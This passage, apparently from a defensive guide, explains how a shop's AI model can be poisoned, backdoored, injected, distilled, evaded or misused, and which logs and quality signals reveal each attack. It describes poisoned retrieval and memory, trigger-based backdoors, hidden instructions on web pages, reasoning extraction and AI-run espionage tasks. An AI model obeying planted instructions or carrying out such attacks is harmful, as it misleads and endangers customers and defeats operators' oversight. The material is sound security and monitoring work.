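Researchers call systems like the shop's, which fetch documents before they answer, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines poisoning in these systems. The attacker adds a small set of documents, *P*, to the original collection, *D*, so the system now searches *D′* = *D* ∪ *P*. The model and the search software stay the same. The attacker writes the new documents so that the search returns them for certain questions, and answers to other questions need not change.

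*Cordon-MAS* (2026) recounts that PoisonedRAG, a 2024 study, showed that a few malicious texts could make a system give answers chosen by the attacker. These replies are difficult to catch because they may be fluent and agree with their source. Some teams ask a model judge whether each reply follows from the retrieved passages, but a poisoned reply passes that check because the passage itself is false. The judge needs a separate source of correct answers, such as the manufacturer's manual. Without one, staff have to check the document's edit history, as with the descaling articles.

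Several newer defences look for poison among the passages that the search has returned:

- *RAGuard* (2026) has the model answer once with all the passages and then once more with each passage removed. With five passages, that means six answers to every question. A passage that greatly changes the answer may be poisoned, but it may also be the only article on the subject.
- *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) retrieves more documents than usual and then filters them, which makes it harder for a few poisoned ones to dominate.
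- *GuardRAG* (2026) examines the passages as a group instead of judging each one separately. It needs no extra training and no extra answers from the model.

These methods all work after the poisoned document has entered the store, as do the five defences that *DenialRAG* (2026) tests. Attackers can adapt to them. *Cordon-MAS* describes an attack called Confundo, which trains a model to write poisoned texts that stay effective after a system has rephrased and re-ranked them. Other detectors look for anomalies in the model's internal activity, which the shop can't see. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes detection as less explored than other defences. The shop would do better to start by controlling who can edit its store and comparing the documents with a known good state than to rely on a filter.

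### Poisoned memory

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, for example about a user's preferences or an unfinished task. An attacker who inserts a false note can influence replies long after the original message is gone.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases, each with both clean and poisoned memory. With clean memory, the models gave the expected answer 91–97% of the time. With poisoned memory and no defences, they gave the attacker's intended answer 55–67% of the time. The poison was designed to affect the questions tested, so the same attacks would corrupt a much smaller share of ordinary conversations.

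The simplest attacks put one plainly harmful note into the agent's memory. Others spread false information across several notes that were each plausible alone and misled the agent only when it retrieved them together. The most difficult attacks used a note that had no effect until a particular situation arose, such as the preparation of a monthly report. Checking each note before the agent saved it stopped many of the simple attacks but was much less reliable against split or dormant ones.

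To find out why, Gao and colleagues removed notes and measured how the reply changed. If *r* is the reply with all the notes and *r*₋ᵢ is the reply without note *i*, the influence of that note is

Δᵢ = *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢ),

where *d* is a measure of the difference between two replies. They then calculated Δᵢ in an ordinary situation and in the one that activates the attack:

activation shift = Δᵢ(trigger) − Δᵢ(normal).

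A large positive shift means the note has little effect in normal use but a strong one once the triggering situation arises. Someone who inspects the note when the agent saves it can't observe Δᵢ(trigger), because that situation hasn't happened yet.

Companies are already trying to promote themselves by influencing assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons containing hidden instructions. When a user clicked one, the instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but these figures don't show how many assistants changed their recommendations. If an attempt worked, each recommendation might still look reasonable, so to detect it, staff would have to notice that one company's name was appearing more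 often or find the note in the assistant's memory.

Reference prompts could miss this kind of poisoning completely. If staff run them from a test account that has never visited such a website, that account's memory stays clean even if customers' accounts have been poisoned.

Providers have more options because they can access the model's internals. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks that induced ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false information about users, and tests detectors that read models' internal activations. The best detectors scored 0.93–0.99 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned example above a random clean one. When transferred to another model, they scored 0.74–0.85, even after an adjustment to match the two models. Defensive instructions in the prompt gave inconsistent results.

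*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also finds that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve notes more freely, but that this gives attackers more opportunities.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker can also poison a model before it is deployed, by planting documents in its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many documents this takes. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and varied the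 amount of clean data for the smaller models. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally without it. Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed.

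In this study, 250 documents were enough to compromise even the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a very large model.

Reference prompts can expose a backdoor only if they contain the trigger, and a similar trigger may not work. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The model continued in English when they gave it a similar trigger. Further training on clean data weakened this backdoor, but only slowly.

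The choice of trigger affects how likely staff are to discover the attack by accident. *PoisonBench* (2024) used the question "What do you think?", which a customer might easily ask, so quality staff could find strange replies in ordinary conversations. If the trigger were a rare string of characters, they would probably see nothing until the attacker used it, though the string would then be in the prompt log.

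The main experiments used models that are small by current standards, and gibberish is easy to notice once it appears. In a more worrying test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers controlled the training data throughout, whereas a real attacker would first have to get poisoned examples into it. The shop can't inspect its provider's training data, so it has to ask where the data came from and how the provider checked it.

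### Poisoned feedback

Providers often train models on people's preferences between replies. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that poisoning 1–5% of the examples in two preference datasets could make a model mention a chosen subject positively or negatively. That attack requires access to the training data, but some systems also learn from users' votes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could change a model trained on user feedback for everyone. The user votes for false or harmful replies that the model sometimes produces by chance. This could teach the model invented facts, or make it write less secure code or false financial news.

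After such an attack, the same false claim may appear in conversations with many unrelated users. Staff can find it by comparing replies with ground truth, but only if they test the right subject. Votes are a poor check because the attacker controls some of them. If the shop measures quality by positive votes, its score may rise while the attack makes the replies worse. The account records behind the votes are more useful because they can show one user repeatedly approving replies on the same unusual subject.

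### Changes to weights, prompts and settings

An intruder or a dishonest employee with access to the system can change it directly by editing the system prompt, changing a setting or replacing the model's weights (its learned parameters). In 2025 MITRE added modifying an AI agent's configuration to its list of attack techniques.

The system prompt is part of every conversation, so a single edit can affect every customer. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a political claim in unrelated conversations. Reference prompts have a good chance of exposing an edit like that. They are less likely to expose an edit that concerns only one brand of coffee machine, and an edit that raises the refund limit might not change the wording of any reply. Altered weights can lower output quality overall, or they can contain a backdoor that reference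 prompts don't trigger.

An authorised update can change a model's outputs in the same way as tampering. To tell them apart, staff need to compare the date the outputs changed with the record of approved updates. They can also compare the live system prompt and settings with an approved copy, and check whether the model file's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) matches that of the approved version.

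The shop's login records may not reveal the intruder, because someone using the stolen contractor account would look like the contractor at work. MITRE notes that attackers who use legitimate credentials are harder to detect. Comparing the system with an approved copy doesn't depend on recognizing a suspicious login. The shop can't do this for weights on the provider's servers, so it has to rely on the provider's assurances and on tests of the model's behaviour.

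### Inputs crafted to cause misclassification

Some AI models sort inputs into categories instead of writing replies. Suppose the shop starts using an image model that examines customers' photos of damaged goods and approves small claims. In an evasion attack, a customer alters a photo so that the model detects a crack in an undamaged glass jug. If *f*(*x*) is the category the model assigns to input *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), even though a person would put both inputs in the same category.

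The output is an ordinary approval, and the model may assign it high confidence. Staff who check a random sample of photos may find a few of these errors, but average accuracy is a poor guide to the losses, because a model that classifies 99% of photos correctly can still approve almost every false claim from an attacker who has learned to produce photos it misclassifies. The claims record may reveal more, especially if one account submits several nearly identical photos until the model accepts one. The shop could also ask some customers to return the item, which would show whether it was really damaged.

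Evasion is hardest to notice when the model's job is to detect attacks. MITRE gives the example of malware that gets past an AI-based detector. The detector then raises no alarm, and its record looks the same as on a day without an attack. EchoLeak relied partly on evasion. Aim Security's researchers worded their email so that Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed it. A team that measured its safety by the number of injections blocked would have seen no sign of the attack.

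### Where each threat leaves signs

The table lists signs that staff could look for. Ordinary faults can also cause many of them, so no single sign proves an attack.

| Threat | Visible sign in outputs | Sign elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Forbidden promises, leaked instructions or an abrupt change of subject in one conversation | The user's message, repeated attempts from one account, tool calls that break policy |
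| Indirect prompt injection | Often none, though crude attacks can cause nonsense or odd links | Instructions in the text the model received, actions that the user didn't request, connections to unfamiliar addresses |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Fluent wrong answers on particular subjects, which agree with the retrieved document | Unexplained edits, or a new document that appears repeatedly for certain questions |
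| Poisoned memory | A lasting bias for one user, or errors in one kind of situation | False notes, and the page or conversation that they came from |
| Poisoned training data with a backdoor | None until the trigger appears | Training data of unknown origin, unusual strings in prompts |
| Poisoned feedback | The same false claim or bias in replies to many users | Votes from a few accounts concentrated on one subject |
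| Altered system prompt or settings | A sudden change for all users, or only on one subject if the edit is narrow | An edit without approval, or a difference from the approved copy |
| Altered weights | A general decline, or none until a trigger appears | A model file that differs from the approved version |
| Evasion input | A wrong category for an input that looks normal to a person | Series of nearly identical inputs, or later evidence that contradicts the decision |

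## Threats that leave the outputs looking normal

An attacker can copy a model, use it to spy on others or run up its owner's bill while every reply stays correct. By contrast, most attacks that change a model's outputs cause a wrong reply somewhere, even if staff rarely see it. A dormant backdoor, for example, produces a bad output once someone triggers it.

To detect these threats, staff have to choose how much activity to look at together. A request is one message to the model, and a session is the series of requests in one conversation or task. One attacker can control thousands of accounts, each of which can have thousands of sessions. An attack may look harmless in each request but be obvious across a group of accounts.

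### How distillation works

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, saves the replies *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and adjusts another model (the student) to reduce

L = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's reply. The student gradually learns to answer as the teacher would. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. When an outsider does it without permission, better replies make better training data, so a high quality score is no evidence against extraction.

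In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, which produced scores for training another model.

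Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, which any business might send. It told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. The pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic therefore needed to examine prompts, timings and payment records across many accounts together. It used classifiers to recognise distillation prompts and separate tools to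 find coordinated accounts. It identified the companies responsible using network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases what other companies had seen.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models quickly, so a fast switch by one account is weak evidence of such a campaign. The evidence is stronger when hundreds of accounts that share payment details switch on the same day.

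### Campaigns with few requests per account

In July 2026, OpenAI disrupted a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines protected reasoning as the model's internal record of working through a task, which can contain information missing from the final answer.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains how the operators tried to get the model's reasoning. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with each request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. They didn't break the encryption or enter a database.

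If the attempt worked, the user received what they had asked for, so a judge that scored only helpfulness would pass the output. A provider could catch this attack in a single request by recording which conversation each block came from and checking that it returned there. OpenAI has since closed a route for replaying another user's block. Anthropic lets only the organisation that made the original request use reasoning from its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

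On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that matched the extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. Users in the first group sent an average of fewer than four matching requests each over the two days. One of the shop's customers might send that many about a single late delivery, so a limit on requests per account would have been little use.

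Anthropic reported another widely spread campaign in September. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If real customers wrote those requests, they would have varied as much as ordinary use does, and a search for repeated wording would have found fewer of them.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
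|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670, over an unstated period |
| Moonshot's proxy network, reported by Tom's Hardware | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 in ten days |
| Reasoning extraction, reported by OpenAI | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | Fewer than 4 in two days |

Averages can hide heavy use by a few accounts. In the February figures, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. Staff should look at both individual accounts and groups.

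### How reliable the figures are

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also published in February, reported the same kind of attack. Google's analysts tracked more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Google said its systems countered the prompts automatically. It attributed the extraction attempts of 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state hackers. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) predicted that other businesses with AI models would soon face extraction attempts too.

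Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that own the models. Anthropic competes with the developers it accused, and used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI attributed a core part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI also published no success rate, so the 16,000 requests can only be counted as attempts. None of the three developers had answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

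Three US agencies have since made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic accused. Some of its details are inconsistent. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's more specific claims, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

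Its advice on monitoring doesn't depend on those claims. The agencies tell providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. Staff can see all three signs in a single account's records. The agencies also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, since distillers spread their requests so that no single company sees the whole campaign.

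### What blocking distillation costs other customers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90–99%. The company restricted where reasoning could be reused, trained two classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and linked signals across accounts. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

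KultureGeek notes that Anthropic itself measured how much reasoning was extracted on its platform, and that nobody has independently audited the results. These measurements can't show whether distillers have moved to another provider. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement in an internal test, where the average success rate of attacks on protected reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. That test doesn't measure how much a student model can learn from ordinary visible answers.

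The defences sometimes affect legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to requests, a provider with 10 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, so a legitimate customer could pay for a reply it never received. If this happened to the shop, its staff would see missing replies and a higher bill, and might look for a fault in their own software.

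Another defence could confuse a deployer even more. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. If a provider wrongly suspected the shop, the assistant's replies could get worse although nothing had changed in the shop's documents, prompts or settings. The agencies report that distillers run their own quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so distillers may notice altered responses sooner than the shop would.

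### Training-data extraction and membership inference

Suppose the shop trains its own small model on old customer conversations. In training-data extraction, a user might type the first few words of an old complaint, and the model would continue with a real customer's name, address and order number. The continuation is fluent, and it does harm because it is accurate.

Staff can detect some leaks of training text by comparing each reply with that text and flagging long exact matches, such as 50 words in a row. They would have to exclude text the model is supposed to repeat, such as the returns policy. Only the provider can compare replies with its own model's training data. A single request can be enough to extract training text, but an attacker may also try thousands of opening phrases and keep the few that work, so staff should check whether any account sends long series of unfinished sentences.

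In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. If the service reveals the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), the attacker can calculate the average loss on a text *x* of *n* tokens,

ℓ(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

and guess that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. Common phrases have a low loss too, so a careful attacker compares the result with that of a second model that never trained on the text.

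If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with one disease, an attacker who correctly guessed that someone's record was in the training data would learn their diagnosis. The attack involves no false output, and the model may not generate a reply at all. A log of which accounts request token probabilities, how often, and for what text can help reveal the attack. However, an attacker interested in one patient may need only a few requests, which any monitoring would probably miss. The hospital would be safer if it withheld the probabilities and tested the model for memorised records before releasing it.

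### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model. The original is unchanged, so it answers reference prompts as before and the file's checksum still matches the approved version. The thief can run the copy on private computers, where neither the provider nor the deployer has any record of its use.

Signs that someone has stolen a model's weights are in the logs of who opened or copied the file and how much data left each machine, provided that the intruder couldn't alter those logs. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A service that sends a million replies a day, at about two kilobytes each, sends only 2 gigabytes of text. Copying the weights in one day would therefore raise outgoing traffic to about 70 times its usual level. A thief who took 1 gigabyte a day would need 140 days but would raise traffic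 by only half, which a busy season could also do.

Security staff should therefore review activity on each machine and staff account over months as well as hours. They also need the schedule of backups and software releases, because these legitimately move the same large files. For the shop's assistant, the provider must do all this work.

### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

The shop's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. Suppose an engineer accidentally publishes the key in some code, and a stranger uses it to run requests at the shop's expense. Those requests go straight to the provider without passing through the shop's serving software, so the shop's own logs and quality scores look normal, and the shop may not notice the misuse until the bill arrives.

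Staff can find the theft sooner by comparing the number of requests the provider recorded for the key each day with the number the shop's software sent. If the provider recorded 9,000 and the shop sent 1,400, something else is using the key, possibly a thief or a forgotten test program. Giving each application its own key makes the source easier to find.

An attacker can also take over a customer's account, perhaps with a password that the customer used on another site. If the attacker asks for the order history and then for a change of delivery address, the assistant handles both requests correctly but for the wrong person. Staff have to compare the session with the account's history, such as its usual devices, locations and times, to notice the attack. A real customer using a new phone on holiday would look much the same, so the shop might ask for email confirmation before changing an address.

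According to Johnson, security experts told reporters that Chinese AI companies obtain thousands of Claude and ChatGPT accounts on black or grey markets. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI described networks of unauthorised resellers in a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee. When a provider finds one stolen or resold account, it should look for others that share its payment details, network addresses or prompts.

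### Misuse by customers

A customer can also misuse a model through their own account. The model does the task well, and the harm lies in the task.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that the group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude collected usernames and passwords, and the hackers stole private data with the ones that worked. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded.

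The hackers broke the operation into small tasks and got Claude to do them by disguising their malicious purpose. A task such as sorting the contents of a database would look like ordinary office work on its own, and a model judge would give Claude a high score for doing it well. The pace was a clearer sign, because at the campaign's peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. But plenty of legitimate software works at that speed, so Anthropic still had to find out what the requests achieved together. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The public account of the campaign rests on Anthropic's own statements.

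Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to ThePrint, AI systems carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, while people often only supervised. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so a provider can't use them to estimate how common misuse is among its own customers.

Sometimes the customer's identity matters as much as the request. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes how someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. This research could help vaccine developers but could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, and the company said it was concerned partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. A score for how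 well Claude wrote the application would not have helped identify that risk.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where the same request, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, could be innocent or abusive. A scammer could likewise ask the shop's assistant to draft a polite message telling people to pay £2 before their parcel can be delivered. The draft might be excellent customer-service writing, so to detect the scam, staff would have to notice that the shop charges no such fee, or that one account had asked for twenty versions with different company names.

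### Resource exhaustion

Some attackers want to make a service slow or expensive. The simplest method is to flood it with long requests. Staff can spot this by checking tokens per minute, first for each account and then for all accounts together, in case the attacker has spread the requests across several accounts.

Models that reason before they answer are open to a less obvious attack, in which the attacker hides a difficult puzzle in a document that the system will retrieve. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the customer's question correctly. The reply looks normal, but the shop pays for the extra reasoning.

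Suppose an ordinary reply uses 600 tokens and a help article with a hidden puzzle adds 12,000. If the assistant retrieves that article for 2% of its 10,000 weekly replies, the average rises to

600 + 0.02 × 12,000 = 840 tokens,

an increase of 40%. The median stays at about 600, because 98% of replies haven't changed. Staff who watch only the median will miss the attack, and those who watch only the average will see a higher cost without knowing why. They should look at the most expensive requests and check which documents those requests have in common. In this example, one article would appear in nearly all of them.

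Latency, the delay before a reply arrives, rises too. A model that produces 100 tokens a second would take two extra minutes on an affected question. Many customers would leave before the answer appeared, and if staff score only completed conversations, the quality score might not fall. It would fall if the shop capped the tokens for each reply, because the model could then reach the limit before it answered. A new model version that reasons for longer can also raise token use and latency, but usually for most questions, not only those that retrieve one article.

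### What quality data can still add

Quality staff may already sort questions by subject, compare replies and check whether customers had to ask again. Grouping the same data by account, and by sets of related accounts, can reveal unusual patterns of use.

One is unusual topic coverage. If *p*ₖ is the share of an account's requests on topic *k*, the entropy

H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

measures how widely its questions are spread. Suppose the shop sorts questions into 16 topics. A customer who asks only about her leaking dishwasher has an entropy of 0. Someone who works through every topic equally, perhaps to copy the assistant's knowledge for a rival shop, has an entropy of 4, the maximum. Neither value is suspicious in a short conversation, but 5,000 questions with an entropy close to either extreme would be odd for a household buying a kettle. When each account sends only four requests, as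 in OpenAI's July case, staff have to calculate the figure for the whole group.

Unusually uniform use is another sign. People make typing errors, change their wording and ask questions at irregular times, whereas a script may fill in the same template every ten seconds. A script may also send no follow-up questions. A customer who doesn't understand how to descale her coffee machine will usually ask again, but someone collecting replies as training data has less reason to. A lack of follow-up questions is a weaker sign when the attacker wants to copy a model's use of tools, since those tasks can take many steps.

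All of these signs also fit legitimate bulk users. A company that translates 50,000 product descriptions sends the same instruction every time, stays on one subject and never asks a follow-up. A university that tests a model on a standard set of questions covers many topics evenly. A real analytics product could send the data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's example with every customer's request.

The patterns therefore suggest that software is sending the requests, but they don't show why. Security records can narrow down the explanation. A translation company usually has one contract and a stable identity, and no obvious reason to open hundreds of accounts under different names. But a university may have hundreds of accounts on one payment method, so shared payment doesn't prove misuse. Unless the harm is immediate, staff can ask the customer about the work before blocking it.

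The shop's own quality monitoring can look like distillation to its provider. The shop sends the same reference prompts every day and never asks a follow-up question. If it uses the provider's model as a judge, it also sends a steady stream of answers to grade against a list of criteria, as DeepSeek did. The shop should run these tests from a named account and tell the provider what they are for. If the provider still restricts that account or alters the replies sent to it, the reference prompts will show a decline that customers aren't experiencing, so staff should compare the results with a sample of live conversations before looking for a fault.

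## Recording one set of logs that serves both purposes

The organization needs one detailed record for every request to link quality records to security records through shared identifiers. A quality engineer can use these records to find the document behind a bad reply, and a security analyst can use them to find every reply that drew on a tampered document.

Logs are often scattered across several systems, and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains that each of Microsoft's own AI platforms has a separate logging mechanism, and advises customers to send all the records to one central workspace. ETSI's logging requirement gives the purposes of the logs but lets the operator choose which fields to record.

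### What one record contains

A log of questions and replies is not enough, because an attack can also arrive in a document that the model retrieves. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes a hypothetical support bot whose developers filter customers' messages and scan replies for secrets. An attacker plants a document with a hidden instruction in the knowledge base, and the bot obeys it when a customer asks an ordinary question. The developers do not check the text that the model receives from the knowledge base, a stage that Bahmad calls the least observable.

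The table shows a complete record for the shop's assistant, from about eight hours after the intruder rewrote the help articles on descaling. The last column gives the matching name in OpenTelemetry, an open-source telemetry standard, as listed in its *Gen AI*.

| Field | Value in this record | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Trace 7d41, reply r-58213 | Trace ID, `gen_ai.response.id` |
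| Session | c-9920 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Account | Customer code k7Qz | None in the generative AI list |
| Time and delay | 13 March, 10:32:07, 2.4 seconds | Start and end of the span |
| Model version | Requested assistant-4, received assistant-4-0213 | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| System prompt and settings | Hash 9f3c, temperature 0.2 | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, none for the hash |
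| Input | Asks how to descale her coffee machine | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Tool call and result | Order lookup, returned "coffee machine K2" | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Retrieved documents | help-117 version 8 (relevance 0.91), help-042 version 3 (0.74) | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Output | Tells her to use the descaler undiluted | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Tokens | 1,840 in, 95 out | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
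| Security verdicts | Injection filter: pass. Leaked-secret check: pass | None in the generative AI list |
| Quality score, added 2 April | Correctness: fail. Contradicts the manufacturer's manual | `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event |

The record has two model names, the one requested and the one that answered, because a provider may answer a request for a general name with a particular dated version. If staff log only the name they requested, they can't tell when the provider switched versions. The hash is a short code calculated from the system prompt and settings. Any edit changes the hash, so staff can check each record against the approved prompt without storing the prompt's text in it.

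The logs should record the version of each retrieved document as well as its identifier. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, which would not be enough here. If someone has corrected a document since the model used it, staff who look it up by identifier alone will find the corrected version and may wrongly blame the model for an error that came from the old one. Staff should also keep old versions of documents for as long as they keep the records that refer to them.

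Tool results matter for a similar reason. Without the delivery notes that the order tool returned, staff could not explain the refund attack.

### From the wrong reply to the document

On 2 April the customer complains that the undiluted descaler has damaged her machine. Staff can trace the cause in five steps:

1. They find her conversation from her account and the date, and open the record for reply r-58213.
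2. They compare the model version and the prompt hash with those of correct replies from the same morning. Both match, so a change to either is an unlikely cause.
3. They open the two documents in the versions that the model received. Version 8 of help-117 tells customers to use the descaler undiluted, while the manual says to mix one part with ten parts of water. The other document doesn't mention dilution.
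4. They open the article's edit history. Version 7 was correct, and the contractor's account saved version 8 at 02:14 on 13 March.
5. They give the document identifier and the time to a security analyst, who finds that the same account edited 39 other articles that night after logging in from an unfamiliar device.

The record proves that the model received the altered article, but not that the article caused the mistake. Here the wording matches closely enough to leave little doubt that it did. In a less obvious case, staff could run the question again without the article and see whether the reply changes.

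The analyst can also search in the other direction, from the forty altered versions to every reply that used one. This gives the shop a list of customers to warn, most of whom will not have complained.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

In OpenTelemetry, a span records one operation from start to end, such as a search of the retrieval store or a call to the model. A trace joins all the spans from one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call in which a model generates a response or a request to use a tool.

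Quality scores usually arrive after the span has ended, sometimes weeks later. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* therefore defines a separate event for them. The event must name the measure, such as relevance, and can include a number, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The label is useful because a score of 1 might mean "relevant" on one scale and "not relevant" on another. Software should attach the event to the span for the reply or, if it doesn't have the span's identifier, include the reply's identifier. A technician's diagnosis can then be linked to the right record even if it arrives two weeks later.

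As TrueFoundry points out, OpenTelemetry transports evaluation results but doesn't produce them, so the shop still needs a judge or a person to grade the outputs. The shop also has to add its own fields for the account, the prompt hash and the security verdicts. The evaluation event could hold some of those verdicts, since OpenTelemetry defines it as covering quality, accuracy "or other characteristics" of an output. A check for leaked passwords in a reply would fit, but a verdict on a login would not.

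The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 reorganised how software records chat history and renamed the field for the provider, version 1.38 added the evaluation event and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. The conventions for generative AI have since moved to a separate repository, where they are still in development. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change its default output yet. Two parts of the shop's system could therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for the new name would miss records stored under the old one without raising an error. Staff should note which version each component follows and convert the names before storing the data.

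### A matching format for security events

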